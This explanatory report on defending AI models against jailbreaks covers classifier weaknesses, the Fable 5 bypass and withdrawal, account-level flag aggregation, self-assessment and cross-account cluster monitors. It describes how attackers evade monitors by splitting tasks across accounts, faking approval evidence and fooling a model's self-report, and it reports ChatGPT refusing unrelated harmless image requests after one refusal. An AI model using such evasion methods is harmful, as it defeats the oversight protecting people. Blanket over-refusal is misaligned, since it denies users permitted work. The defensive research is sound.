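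*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested defences on two small open-weight models and GPT-4.1-mini. It found that classifier-based filters gave limited protection and made the system refuse more harmless requests. The paper's main comparison, of defences that use prompts or extra training, shows that testing against only one attack can be misleading. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the training methods cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 90% of goals to zero. Against another adaptive attack, the success rate was 96% with the same method and 88% with no defence.

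The researchers' own method trains the model to state the purpose of a request before answering it. It was the most consistent defence in the comparison, but the most effective attack still achieved 49% of its goals on one model. The models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The finding that success rates vary between attacks is more likely to hold over time.

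### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a single reported bypass led to the worldwide withdrawal of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. They share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards.

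The US government learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, and on June 12 it imposed export controls on both models, citing national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

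Anthropic objected the same day. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a summary of its statement, the company called the decision a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new models. Cybersecurity experts urged the government to lift the ban, according to a June 15 report linked in Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

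On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Fable's return and fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

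Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could reproduce the exploit demonstration. All eight that it tested did so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic also says the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour within its safety margin, and that the work involved was routine for people who defend software.

This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker little that was new. It is less convincing about the technique itself, since an attacker would care whether it also worked on tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such ability. The government had to decide within days of the launch, when this possibility would have been harder to rule out.

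The government also had a reason for concern apart from the vulnerabilities, because an outside team had found a gap within three days in what Anthropic had called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. But a rule that required withdrawing a model over any gap would remove every model that UK AISI has tested. Anthropic's warning about the industry is persuasive against such a rule, but much less so against one that depends on how serious the jailbreak is. This dispute prompted Anthropic and its partners to start drafting their severity scale.

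The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers one known technique. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If it did give useful help in 1% of cases, an attacker would have an even chance of getting it at least once in 69 independent attempts. The figure also does not measure how well the classifier blocks new variations. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

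### Repair after a breach

A provider can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, and paid bounties give people who find one a reason to report it instead of publishing or selling it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a new scheme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

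The provider then has to reproduce the jailbreak and judge its severity. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to deploy a preliminary fix as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A better fix usually requires training the classifier on new examples of the attack, testing it against the original technique and checking that it still lets ordinary requests through.

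OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with all safeguards running. After OpenAI did further work on the safeguards, the model completed none of the tasks under the same attack. The original weakness was serious because the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model scored 83.0%, against 83.6% without the jailbreak.

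Old jailbreaks can start working again when a company trains a new model, so providers keep them as tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new automated attacks. Fixing a weakness in one domain may not help in others. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

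A classifier that isn't updated becomes less effective as attackers invent new methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

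The researchers then retrained the detector every week, adding its own labels for that week's prompts to the training data without having people check them. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as having people label every prompt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 231 of them for even odds of getting a jailbreak past the retrained detector, compared with 17 for the detector that was never retrained.

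Self-training works because most new jailbreaks resemble old ones. The detector flags a slightly altered version, and training on that example helps it catch the next alteration. Self-training fails against a completely new method because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake.

For such cases Piet and colleagues built a second system that checks what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the possible jailbreak from the question in the prompt, attaches the jailbreak to other questions already known to be harmful, and tests whether a model answers them. A jailbreak that gets answers to several unrelated harmful questions is almost certainly universal, even if its style is new. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector missed. The researchers suggest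 using it to alert human analysts, who can then supply correct labels.

The study used single messages that people wrote in 2023 and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew that the detector trained on its own labels could try to mislead it gradually. The results are therefore good evidence for frequent retraining against jailbreaks that spread through public forums, but provide little evidence about its effect against a skilled attacker working in private.

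### Does a higher cost protect anyone?

UK AISI has found a way past every system it has tested, and its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked across long tasks as well as on isolated questions. When providers fix the known holes, testers find others. This suggests that classifiers can make a dangerous model safe only until someone tries hard enough to get past them.

The work needed for an attack rose from ten minutes to seven hours in about six months. Breaking the strongest models in FAR.AI's test by random search would take at least 240 times as much effort as breaking the weakest. Someone with little skill who copies tricks from a forum will now usually fail against the best-defended models. Most of the people Anthropic designed its weapons safeguards to stop fit this description.

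OpenAI also argues that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for every exchange with the model would soon find the work impractical, because useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. The argument is sound for narrow jailbreaks, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to start again each time. That is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks, and why UK AISI's success in finding them is the most troubling result for its defences.

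How much protection layered classifiers provide depends on who is attacking. If breaking them takes seven hours of expert work, that is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but not for a state-sponsored group, which can do it in an ordinary working day. If the expert publishes the method, others can use it without repeating that work until the provider notices and repairs the weakness.

An attacker can also switch to a less protected model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its results, argues that public safety depends heavily on the least protected capable model within reach. In July 2026, an attacker could find a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $24. As with open-weight models, this means Fable 5's classifiers mainly protect the abilities in which Fable 5 is ahead.

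On balance, the evidence supports treating classifiers as a way to delay attackers. An attacker who needs hours to find a jailbreak will usually fail many times first, which gives the provider a chance to intervene before an attempt succeeds. The provider loses that chance if the classifier assesses each request separately, because it then doesn't detect the repeated attempts.

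## How can a provider notice that someone keeps trying?

To notice repeated attempts, a provider has to keep some information from each one, such as a score, and combine it with information from later attempts. It can do this within a single conversation, across everything one account sends, or across many accounts.

| Span | What the provider can add up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Rewordings after a refusal, or questions that become more dangerous step by step | Anything the user did in an earlier chat |
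| One account | Flags from all of a user's conversations over days or months | A user who divides the attempts among several accounts |
| Many accounts | Similar requests from accounts that seem unconnected | Attempts that do not resemble one another |

Monitoring over a wider span provides more evidence about attackers, but it also takes in far more harmless activity and requires storing more data. Kovacs describes an Anthropic system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that is meant to make such monitoring possible for customers with zero data retention.

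### Adding up the flags on one account

Suppose an input classifier flags 0.1% of messages from harmless users and 5% of messages from probers (people who keep looking for a way past the safeguards). Even the rate for probers is low, because many of their messages are ordinary follow-ups or are disguised well enough to avoid a flag. Suppose also that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a prober, and that the classifier has flagged five of the 200 messages sent by one account.

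A prober's message is 50 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless user's (5% ÷ 0.1%), so each flag multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a prober by 50. If an account had sent only one message and it was flagged, the chance that the account belonged to a prober would still be only 0.5%.

Messages without a flag count in the user's favour. The classifier passes 95% of a prober's messages and 99.9% of a harmless user's, so each unflagged message multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.951. For the whole account:

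1. The five flags multiply the odds by 50⁵ = 312,500,000.
2. The other 195 messages multiply them by (0.95 ÷ 0.999)¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.000055.
3. Together they multiply the odds by about 17,000.
4. The odds were 1 to 9,999 at the start, so they are now about 17,000 to 9,999, or 1.7 to 1.
5. As a probability, that is 1.7 ÷ 2.7, or about 63%.

One flag more or less makes a large difference:

| Flags in 200 messages | Odds multiplied by about | Chance that the account belongs to a prober |
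|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 330 | 3% |
| 5 | 17,000 | 63% |
| 6 | 900,000 | 99% |

A provider can use a sequential test, which updates the result after every message and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of waiting for 200 messages. The test keeps a running total of logarithms because adding them is easier than multiplying. With natural logarithms, each flag adds 3.91 and each unflagged message subtracts 0.05, so about 78 unflagged messages cancel out one flag.

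When the total reaches 9.21, there is a 50% chance that the account belongs to a prober. On these assumptions, a prober would reach that total after about 70 messages on average. At most 1 harmless account in about 10,000 would ever reach it, no matter how many messages its owner sent.

A plain running total has trouble with people who change their behaviour. After 1,000 messages without a flag it stands at about −50, and it would take 13 flags just to bring it back to zero. If someone then stole the account and began probing, the alarm would come very late. A common solution is to stop the total from falling below zero:

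G*ᵢ* = max(0, G*ᵢ*₋₁ + ℓ*ᵢ*)

Here G*ᵢ* is the total after message *i*, and ℓ*ᵢ* is what that message adds or subtracts. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It reacts much faster to a change, but the limit of 1 harmless account in 10,000 no longer holds. Each return to zero gives a harmless user another chance to trigger a false alarm, so a harmless account that stays active long enough will eventually trigger one.

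### When an honest job sets off the classifier

The calculation assumes that the classifier flags every harmless user at the same rate, but some people's work gets them flagged more often. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 accounts belong to microbiologists or security testers, and that the classifier flags 2% of their harmless messages. The average rate for all harmless users rises only from 0.1% to 0.102%, so the provider would probably not notice anything wrong. But the chance that an account with five flags in 200 messages belongs to a prober falls from 63% to about 2%.

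To get this result, take each group's number of accounts and multiply it by how much better the group explains the five flags than an ordinary user does:

| Group | Accounts in 10,000 | How much better the group explains the flags | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless users | 9,989 | 1 | 9,989 |
| Probers | 1 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Harmless professionals | 10 | 76,000 | 760,000 |

The probers' share of the total is 17,000 ÷ 787,000, or 2.2%. The number of flags fits a professional better than a prober, because a professional would average four flags in 200 messages and a prober ten. There are also ten times as many professionals as probers.

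Collecting more messages would help a test that allowed for such professionals, because rates of 2% and 5% become easier to tell apart. But a test that still assumed a rate of 0.1% would become more likely to raise a false alarm about them. With the numbers used here, the running total rises on average for anyone whose messages are flagged more than about 1.3% of the time, so a microbiologist with a 2% rate would eventually set off the alarm, typically after a few hundred messages.

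Flags can also have a common cause. A microbiologist who pastes the same manuscript into the chat five times in one afternoon may get five flags for one paragraph. The calculation treats these flags as independent and multiplies the odds by 50 for each. If the provider counted them as a single flag, the same record would multiply the odds by about 0.003 instead of 17,000 and would be strong evidence that the user is harmless. Probers' flags come in bursts too, so the right multiplier is between these two figures.

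A provider can reduce both errors by comparing an account with others used for similar work, and by counting separate subjects instead of messages. Even then, the provider cannot determine the user's purpose from a count of flags.

### Polite requests leave little to add up

The same running total can work inside a single conversation, with each message adding to it or subtracting from it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models, using 6,000 four-message conversations in which attacks approached a harmful goal gradually. A scorer rated every message, and the monitor added up how much more typical each rating was of harmful messages than of harmless ones.

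The attacks worked in 2,526 of the conversations, and the monitor flagged 306 of these (12%). It also flagged 523 (15%) of the 3,474 conversations in which the attack failed, so an alarm was slightly less likely when a jailbreak succeeded. The monitor also did not consistently flag more conversations for models that were jailbroken more often. Attacks worked in 75.7% of DeepSeek-R1's conversations and the monitor flagged 12.7% of them, while attacks worked in 21.0% of Gemma 4's conversations and the monitor flagged 26.8%.

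A burglar could learn a lot by asking a chatty neighbour when the family next door goes on holiday, whether they take the dog, and who waters the plants. Friendly people ask these questions as often as burglars do, so each question scores close to zero for how much more typical it is of a burglar, and the running total stays close to zero too. If the questions are a little more polite than average, they even lower the total. The danger comes from how the questions fit together, which a sum of separate ratings doesn't measure.

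A monitor can recover some of it by rereading the whole conversation after each message. The design that Pratap and colleagues audited reads the conversation so far, and its developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. The developers had not specified how the monitor should use accumulated evidence to decide when to stop, so the auditors supplied the running total themselves. According to the audit, individual requests in the original benchmark were also more suspicious. The 12% is therefore stronger evidence against adding up message scores than against conversation monitors in general.

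Half of the audit's records came from a keyword-only scorer, which would miss any polite rewording, and the published totals combine them with the half scored by a language model. A running total also has little time to grow over four messages. The conversations without a jailbreak seem to have been failed attacks, which a monitor should flag, so the 15% is not an ordinary false-positive rate.

### What happens when the user opens a new chat

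A service can also let one refusal affect the rest of a conversation without keeping a running total. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) describes 30 conversations with ChatGPT on November 14, 2025, that began with a request to remove the watermark from a photograph in a property listing. ChatGPT refused, then also refused 116 of 120 requests for unrelated pictures in the same conversations, including a coffee cup on a table. In ten conversations that did not begin with the watermark request, it produced all 40 pictures requested.

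Opening a new chat removed the block. Over the 30 sessions, DeVilling received no warning and saw no sign that ChatGPT was becoming stricter with the account. DeVilling infers that ChatGPT's safeguards worked only within a session, or that any checks on the account worked too slowly for the experiment to detect.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. One person ran it on one day, with a minor copyright violation instead of a jailbreak. OpenAI might have logged the requests silently, reviewed them weeks later, or reserved its account checks for more serious subjects. OpenAI did treat flagged accounts more strictly by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

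But the company had evidence, because the same person had made the same forbidden request 30 times in a day. A running total like the one above would have raised an alarm within the first few sessions. Either OpenAI did not count these refusals against the account, or it counted them with no effect that the user could see.

### A model that reports on its own conversations

Anthropic has chosen to keep such a count hidden. Since June 2026 it has used a system called self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues described that October. After each response, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

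This takes little extra compute because the model still has its calculations for the whole conversation in memory. It only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything from the start. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra compute at less than 2%. The user does not see the assessment, and the software leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

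At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. More capable models are better at self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports a test of four models of different sizes, in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic trained the models on assessments written by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that had read the full safety rules. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud or of cyberattacks from the training data, the models still recognised nearly as many cases of whichever kind was missing. This is an advantage over a probe, which learns only the categories in its training data.

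A single flag is still weak evidence. A flag from a classifier with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 78. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Anthropic therefore groups each day's flags by organisation and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags.

The grouping has to allow for an organisation's size. A harmless company that holds 10,000 conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags, which might be more than the number of correct flags a small criminal group would collect. The priority scores help because false flags with high scores should be rarer, but neither account gives a false-positive rate for high-priority flags alone.

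Some cases stand out whatever the customer's size. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment found that a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A harmless customer would need about 10 million conversations to be falsely flagged that many times. In September the system also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate online scams.

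The results are much worse when the assessment is used to block answers in real time. In Anthropic's test, this reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that attackers learn from a live block which message to change before they try again. The silent version avoids this, but it cannot take back an answer already given.

If a provider asks a model to report on itself, a jailbreak that got the model to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A small separate classifier understands less, but the jailbreak has not been influencing it throughout the conversation. O'Shei, a software developer, expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

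The available numbers support the objection to some extent. A second look helps, but an attacker who has fooled a model once will often fool it again. About two-thirds of the successful attacks in Anthropic's test still succeeded with self-assessment as a live block. In OpenAI's bounty experiment, roughly 60% of the successes remained after the same model gave them a second reading.

The objection is much weaker for repeated probing, however. Someone searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first. In those conversations the model refused because it detected a harmful request, so it should also judge them correctly afterwards. Self-assessment can therefore flag the account based on the failed attempts, even if it would have missed the successful one. It offers much less protection against someone who already has a working jailbreak from elsewhere and never fails.

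### Looking across accounts

A person with ten accounts can keep the number of flags on each one low. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such connections while the requests are still coming in. It handles each request in four steps:

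1. An ordinary monitor, in this case the small language model GPT-4.1-mini, reads the request together with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the same text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. The software looks for a cluster, meaning a group of similar earlier requests, to which the new one belongs. It stores the request there with its score and discards exact copies.
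4. If the request or its cluster is suspicious enough, a language model reads the request next to the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, whichever accounts they came from. It then allows or refuses the request. All other requests go through without this review.

In the third step, the software compares the new embedding *e* with the centre *cⱼ* of each cluster *j* by calculating *e* · *cⱼ*, a measure of similarity, and picks the cluster with the highest value. If that value is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. This is much faster than comparing the request with every stored one. If 100,000 earlier requests form 2,000 clusters, the software makes 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

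A request can trigger the review in the fourth step if its own score is high, though not high enough for an immediate refusal, or if its cluster has built up evidence from other sessions. To check the cluster, the software adds its *k* highest scores and tests whether the sum exceeds a threshold. It also requires at least *k* earlier requests above a minimum score, so one very suspicious message in the cluster is not enough for this second trigger. With made-up settings of *k* = 5 and a threshold of 2, five requests that score 0.45 each would add up to 2.25 and lead to a review, although none of them looks alarming alone.

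The review is slow and expensive, but few requests need it. For about 99% of traffic, the monitor added almost no delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cyberattack exercises split across separate accounts. They hid these among records of ordinary programming and web-browsing tasks, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. They compared the monitor with GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each conversation separately. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of the campaign's harmful requests.

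| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
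| 100 | Each conversation separately, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor did better in every comparison. At the more sensitive setting, it detected the same share of campaigns as the ordinary monitor, with fewer than half as many false alarms.

It also caught them sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. The measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns. Detection after about 25 steps is early enough to interrupt a long break-in, but far too late to stop an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

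The false-positive rates are too high for a large public service. In a test with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 harmless conversations include a refusal. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of real traffic, roughly a thirtieth of that. A provider could still use a cluster monitor to choose cases for human review, where a mistake does not interrupt anyone's work.

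Real attacks are also far rarer than 1 conversation in 100. If harmless traffic grows tenfold and the false-positive rate stays the same, there are ten times as many false alarms for the same number of attacks. To reduce them, the provider must require more evidence before refusing, which means missing more campaigns. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor still outperforms the ordinary one when harmless traffic becomes very large, but by a smaller margin. The table does not show this directly, because the rows for the two traffic levels use different false-positive rates. They say the monitor works best when a provider can filter the traffic first, leaving less harmless material to search.

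### Old attempts give new ones away

After these tests, six red teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, and they sent more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user names. This testing showed that parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor so that it matches each request to several related clusters and ranks the stored evidence by how suspicious it is.

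The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreak attempts, though it was not designed to. People looking for a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of the same text, even after they switch to a new account. Each version may look harmless enough to pass, but the versions end up in one cluster, so the reviewing model can read several of them together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had seen more related activity in other sessions.

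More activity within one conversation had less effect. The share of harmful requests that the monitor flagged rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, however long the conversation became. This fits the audit by Pratap and colleagues, in which a single conversation often contained too little evidence. It also suggests a provider gains more from connecting sessions than from watching each session more closely.

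The six red teamers sent 100,000 attacks, so they were bound to repeat themselves, and real attackers may do so less often. But the red teamers reused material even though they knew exactly how the monitor worked. An attacker who invents a completely new approach for every attempt has to do more work and loses much of the benefit of learning from earlier failures.

Attackers can target the monitor's reviewing model itself, because it reads text they have written. In 644 sessions, the red teamers tried to mislead it with false evidence that their requests had been approved. The monitor caught 528 of these (82%), which is a good result for a single layer, but it missed the other 116.

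Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that a similar monitor cut the success rates of two standard iterative attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the monitor still got through. Their monitor had only the text of the requests. A provider also knows which account sent each request, and can use account information to connect requests that look nothing alike.

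## How can monitoring tell a coordinated attack from curiosity?

Once a provider has connected related requests, on one account or across many, it still has to work out who sent them and why. A bored student and a criminal group can set off the same alarm. How seriously the provider should take the alarm depends partly on how common each kind of sender is, and there is little evidence about that.

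### Why people try to jailbreak chatbots

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get something the chatbot had refused to give them. Most of the others had never been refused. Of the 351 people who had been refused, 231, or about two in three, tried to get past the refusal.

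They gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and getting specific information. Only two wrote in a different reason. One was working on a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The survey dates from mid-2024 and depends on what people were willing to admit. "Specific information" could be almost anything, and someone who wanted it for a crime would probably not have said so. Grosse and Ebert also defined jailbreaking so broadly that it could include asking again.

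Enthusiasts describe similar motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately got language models to misbehave, including research scientists, an artist and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm. Many did it out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped to make the models safer. The researchers had looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity.

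Other studies of enthusiasts and professionals have the same limitation, because people with something to hide don't post their chats or volunteer for interviews. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built *RICoTA*, a set of 609 test prompts, from conversations posted on a forum in which users tested a Korean social chatbot or played games with it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes professional motives, such as checking a model against European law, and reports that competitions first drew some researchers to the subject.

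Conversation logs don't record what users wanted. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from public collections in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They considered intent too hard to measure, so they counted a jailbreak attempt whenever software rated the user's messages as toxic, and a success when it rated the model's answers as toxic too. About 5% of conversations met this definition. This is a poor estimate of how common jailbreaking is, because an obscene joke could count as an attempt while a polite request for help with nerve gas might not.

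Creo and colleagues also compared the attempts with ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. The average difference was 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat anything below 0.15 as negligible. A monitor that looked for unusually elaborate prompts would therefore miss most of these attempts.

None of these studies shows what share of jailbreak attempts comes from people who intend harm. If about a quarter of regular users have tried a jailbreak, most of them must be harmless. But a few attackers with automated tools could send a large share of the attempts.

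### Six signals and their innocent explanations

Many near-identical prompts can mean that someone is searching for wording that works. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes high similarity among refused prompts as a strong indicator of this. Similarity is better evidence when the prompts come from one account than when they come from several, because people copy jailbreaks from each other. In the user study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 95.3% of participants in the "expert" groups imitated existing jailbreak prompts, often reusing the same keywords. When a new jailbreak becomes popular on a forum, many unconnected people may send versions of it on the same day.

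Persistence after a refusal means little by itself, since two-thirds of the people in the British survey who had met a refusal did not accept it. A user may be annoyed, or the model may have misunderstood. Someone who rewords a question three times and leaves is behaving like an ordinary user. Longer persistence is more informative, because trying a new method every day for three weeks takes far more work than curiosity usually explains, though a dedicated hobbyist or an unregistered researcher might do the same.

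A request for detailed information that could cause severe harm, such as the exact conditions for growing a dangerous virus, increases the potential harm more than the likelihood of an attack. Specialists ask the most specific questions because they need the answers for their work. An openly stated wish to cause harm is stronger evidence, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that it often comes from an unsophisticated user, since capable attackers hide their purpose. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers, and it now looks more at how they organise their work.

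A user who moves from testing jailbreaks to using them is harder to explain innocently. People who jailbreak for fun often stop once they succeed, while an attacker starts using the method that worked. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. An academic could produce a similar pattern by trying several jailbreaks and then measuring the best one on hundreds of test questions. So could a company that tries out prompts before launching a product, although its requests would be about a different subject.

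Shared payment or network details can reveal that several accounts belong to the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that switching accounts takes an attacker time and may require new payment methods. This gives the attacker a reason to reuse existing details, which links the accounts. But shared details don't prove that one person controls the accounts, since students at one university can share an internet address and a family can share a bank card.

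Correctly linking accounts to the same group may reveal little about what each account does. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a small group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, but eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Account details can also point to a victim. In spring 2026 a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign with stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, and the campaign's traffic was mixed with traffic from the keys' real owners.

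Accounts that behave alike are a familiar sign of fraud on social networks and review sites. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists several kinds of detectors that look for groups of accounts with matching behaviour or sudden bursts of activity. But a teacher who gives a class the same exercise to do with a chatbot would also create such a burst.

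How a group reacts to the provider can be more revealing. It is suspicious when the provider bans an account and a new one takes over its work, as happened in networks of fake accounts that Anthropic found, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts. A quick move to a new model is much weaker evidence, because many honest customers do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

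### Three cases from Anthropic's misuse report

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines as well as weapons, so the block alone did not show bad intent. But the application indicated that the work would be done at a military research institute, and the combination led Anthropic to investigate.

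One investigation found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform routed their traffic through the United States to hide its origin. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. The investigation began because of the severity of the request and the link to a military institute, and the connected accounts were discovered later.

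Network details were more important in another biology case. Someone had opened the account shortly before using it, with a randomly generated email address, and logged in through proxies (intermediary servers) that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. These signs correctly pointed to a hidden operation. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that added up the flags on this account would have treated these customers as one person.

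The largest case was a campaign that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. They wanted to train Alibaba's own models on Claude's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Anthropic meant to keep that reasoning hidden, so extracting it was a kind of jailbreak. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and the operators added the same instruction to each request.

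One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies on home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to another. Coincidence can't plausibly explain so much repetition followed by such a quick move. But the accounts served more than one organisation, since some also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

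Proxies and false identities show that someone is hiding, but the reason can be ordinary. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so people there have to disguise their location to use it for anything, including homework. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

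Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are all successful detections. The report gives no count of investigations that turned out to concern innocent users, and nobody can count the campaigns Anthropic missed. Some of its discoveries also began outside its monitoring. For example, a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

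### A student, a biologist and forty new accounts

Three invented examples show how the signals work together.

| | Student | Biologist | Forty new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five versions of one role-play | Different questions about the same virus | Small variations on one jailbreak |
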